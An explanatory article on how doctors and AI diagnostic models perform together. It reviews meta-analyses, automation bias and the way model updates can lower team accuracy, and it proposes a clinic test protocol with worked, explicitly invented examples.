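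Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a successor limited to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It describes a system of AI agents that searches for new studies, extracts their results and updates the analysis as more appear. The system's first published run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

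| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The pattern therefore also holds for generative AI. But only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of this newer research cannot show whether the person added anything. In the new analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding, since anything that makes people follow a stronger AI more often will raise their scores, whether or not they recognise its mistakes.

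These associations do not establish causes, because studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it probably has few that test the strongest models of late 2026. Evidence from doctors is also limited. In 20 of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants had no relevant expertise.

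### Automation bias and training

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than other evidence, including one's own judgement. It can make a doctor accept a wrong diagnosis, or skip a lesion because the software did not flag it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to dismiss good advice because it comes from a machine.

The same group can rely on an AI both too much and too little. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in the skin-cancer study gave up about half of their right answers but kept about half of their wrong ones. Telling them to trust the AI less would have led them to keep more of their right answers, but also more of their wrong ones. They needed a better way to tell which advice to follow.

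Some methods seem to help people rely on AI appropriately. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, the methods with positive results included offering a second opinion and cognitive forcing, which slows people down or makes them answer before seeing the advice. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, and neither did explanations based on similar examples or on the features behind an answer. Overall, seven of the studies reported a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five reported a negative effect and six reported no effect.

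Training that covers only the medical task may not be enough to teach people when to rely on an AI. Participants in the skin-cancer experiment had to memorise five warning signs of the disease beforehand, but during the experiment they never learned which of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants in the review and logic experiments got feedback after every question, and those teams did beat the AI. The tasks differed too much for this to prove that feedback was the reason. Still, a clinic could reasonably have new users practise on past cases that include the model's typical mistakes, and show them the biopsy result after each one.

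### Unfamiliar systems

Practice is not always possible. Tomsett and colleagues consider military coalitions, in which an analyst may have to use a partner's software for the first time during an operation. They use the term "rapid trust calibration" for judging such a system quickly, case by case, and argue that this requires both an explanation and an estimate of what the system does not know.

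In one example, software identifies enemy vehicles from images. An explanation shows that the software relied on a vehicle's camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, so the identification may be wrong. Another vehicle has a pattern that was absent from the training data. An explanation might then be meaningless, but a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty would warn the analyst.

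This proposal is not backed by an experiment, and the evidence on explanations gives reason for caution. The camouflage example is more promising than most because the explanation gives the analyst a fact to check against their own knowledge. A doctor on their first day at the clinic could use similar information, such as a note that the model was trained on few phone photographs.

### When an update makes the team worse

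When a model changes, what people have learned about its weaknesses may no longer apply. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a 2019 user study by Bansal and others in which improving the AI reduced the team's performance.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 lesions, 80 are photographed with the clinic's camera and 20 with a phone. The old model is right on 74 of the camera photographs but only 6 of the phone photographs. The doctor has noticed this, so follows the model on the camera photographs and judges the phone photographs without it, getting 15 of the 20 right.

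| | Camera (80) | Phone (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Doctor with old model | 74 | 15 | 89 |
| New model alone | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| Doctor with new model, same habits | 70 | 15 | 85 |

The update makes the model eight points more accurate but the team four points less accurate. A developer who tested only the model would report an improvement. The doctor might not notice the drop for months, because the new mistakes are on photographs where the model used to be reliable.

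### A test protocol

The clinic should first test the doctors alone, the model alone and the doctors with the model on past lesions with confirmed diagnoses. Half of the doctors could judge one set of lesions alone and a second set with the model, while the other half do the reverse. That way, each set is judged both with and without the model, but no doctor sees the same lesion twice. The doctors should see the model's advice as they would in daily work. A smaller test that asks them for an answer before showing the advice can then show whether they are abandoning right answers or failing to correct wrong ones.

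The clinic also needs to decide in advance what the doctors and the model together must outperform. If the law or the clinic's own policy requires a doctor to decide every case, outperforming doctors who work without the model may be enough to justify using it. If the model could handle some cases by itself, the team should outperform both the doctors alone and the model alone.

An ordinary sample contains too few of the model's mistakes to show whether doctors catch them. If doctors reject 12 of 20 wrong answers, the 95% interval for their true rejection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If they reject 60 of 100, it runs from about 50% to 69%, and it should be wider if several doctors judged the same lesions. The clinic can add more of the model's errors to the test. Real past mistakes are better than invented ones, which may be too easy to spot. The added errors belong in simulated cases,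 never in the care of actual patients.

Seeding a test with extra wrong advice makes the model look less accurate than it is, so the results must be adjusted to the model's accuracy in practice. Suppose doctors follow 90% of right advice and reject 60% of wrong advice in the test, and the model is right 95% of the time in practice. The estimated team accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 88.5%, which is 6.5 points below the model alone. The true figure may differ because doctors may become less watchful when mistakes are rare.

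Results by confidence level show where the doctors help. The table gives invented figures for the doctor who scored 84 in the first example.

| Model's confidence | Model right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more (50 lesions) | 47 | 46 of 47 | 0 of 3 | 46 |
| 70% to 89% (30 lesions) | 22 | 19 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 24 |
| Below 70% (20 lesions) | 11 | 7 of 11 | 7 of 9 | 14 |

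The doctor improves the uncertain cases but catches none of the confident mistakes. If a larger test showed the same thing, telling doctors to be more careful in general would not address the problem. Having a second reader check a random sample of the confident cases might be a better use of their time.

Counting every mistake equally can also favour the wrong arrangement. In the skin-cancer experiment, Cao and colleagues collected 750 answers, 150 of them about melanomas. The table counts each of the AI's 15 answers 50 times to match that total, and treats a missed cancer as either four or ten times as bad as a false alarm.

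| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Cost at 4 to 1 | Cost at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 32 | 321 | 449 | 641 |
| People with the AI | 34 | 215 | 351 | 555 |
| AI alone | 50 | 100 | 300 | 600 |

The AI alone has the lowest weighted error total when a missed cancer counts as much as four false alarms, and the team has the lowest once it counts for more than about seven. All 50 of the AI's misses come from a single photograph, so little can be inferred from these figures about real screening. They do show why the clinic should set its weights before it sees the results, and include the doctors' time in the comparison.

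Finally, the clinic should repeat the test after a change of model, camera, display or patient group. It can keep a hidden set of confirmed cases and run every update on it before doctors see the new version. If the new version makes as many errors as the old one but on different lesions, the doctors' habits of relying on it may no longer suit it, and the clinic should tell them what has changed and test them again. A yearly test is sensible even without an update, because the doctors' habits can change too.
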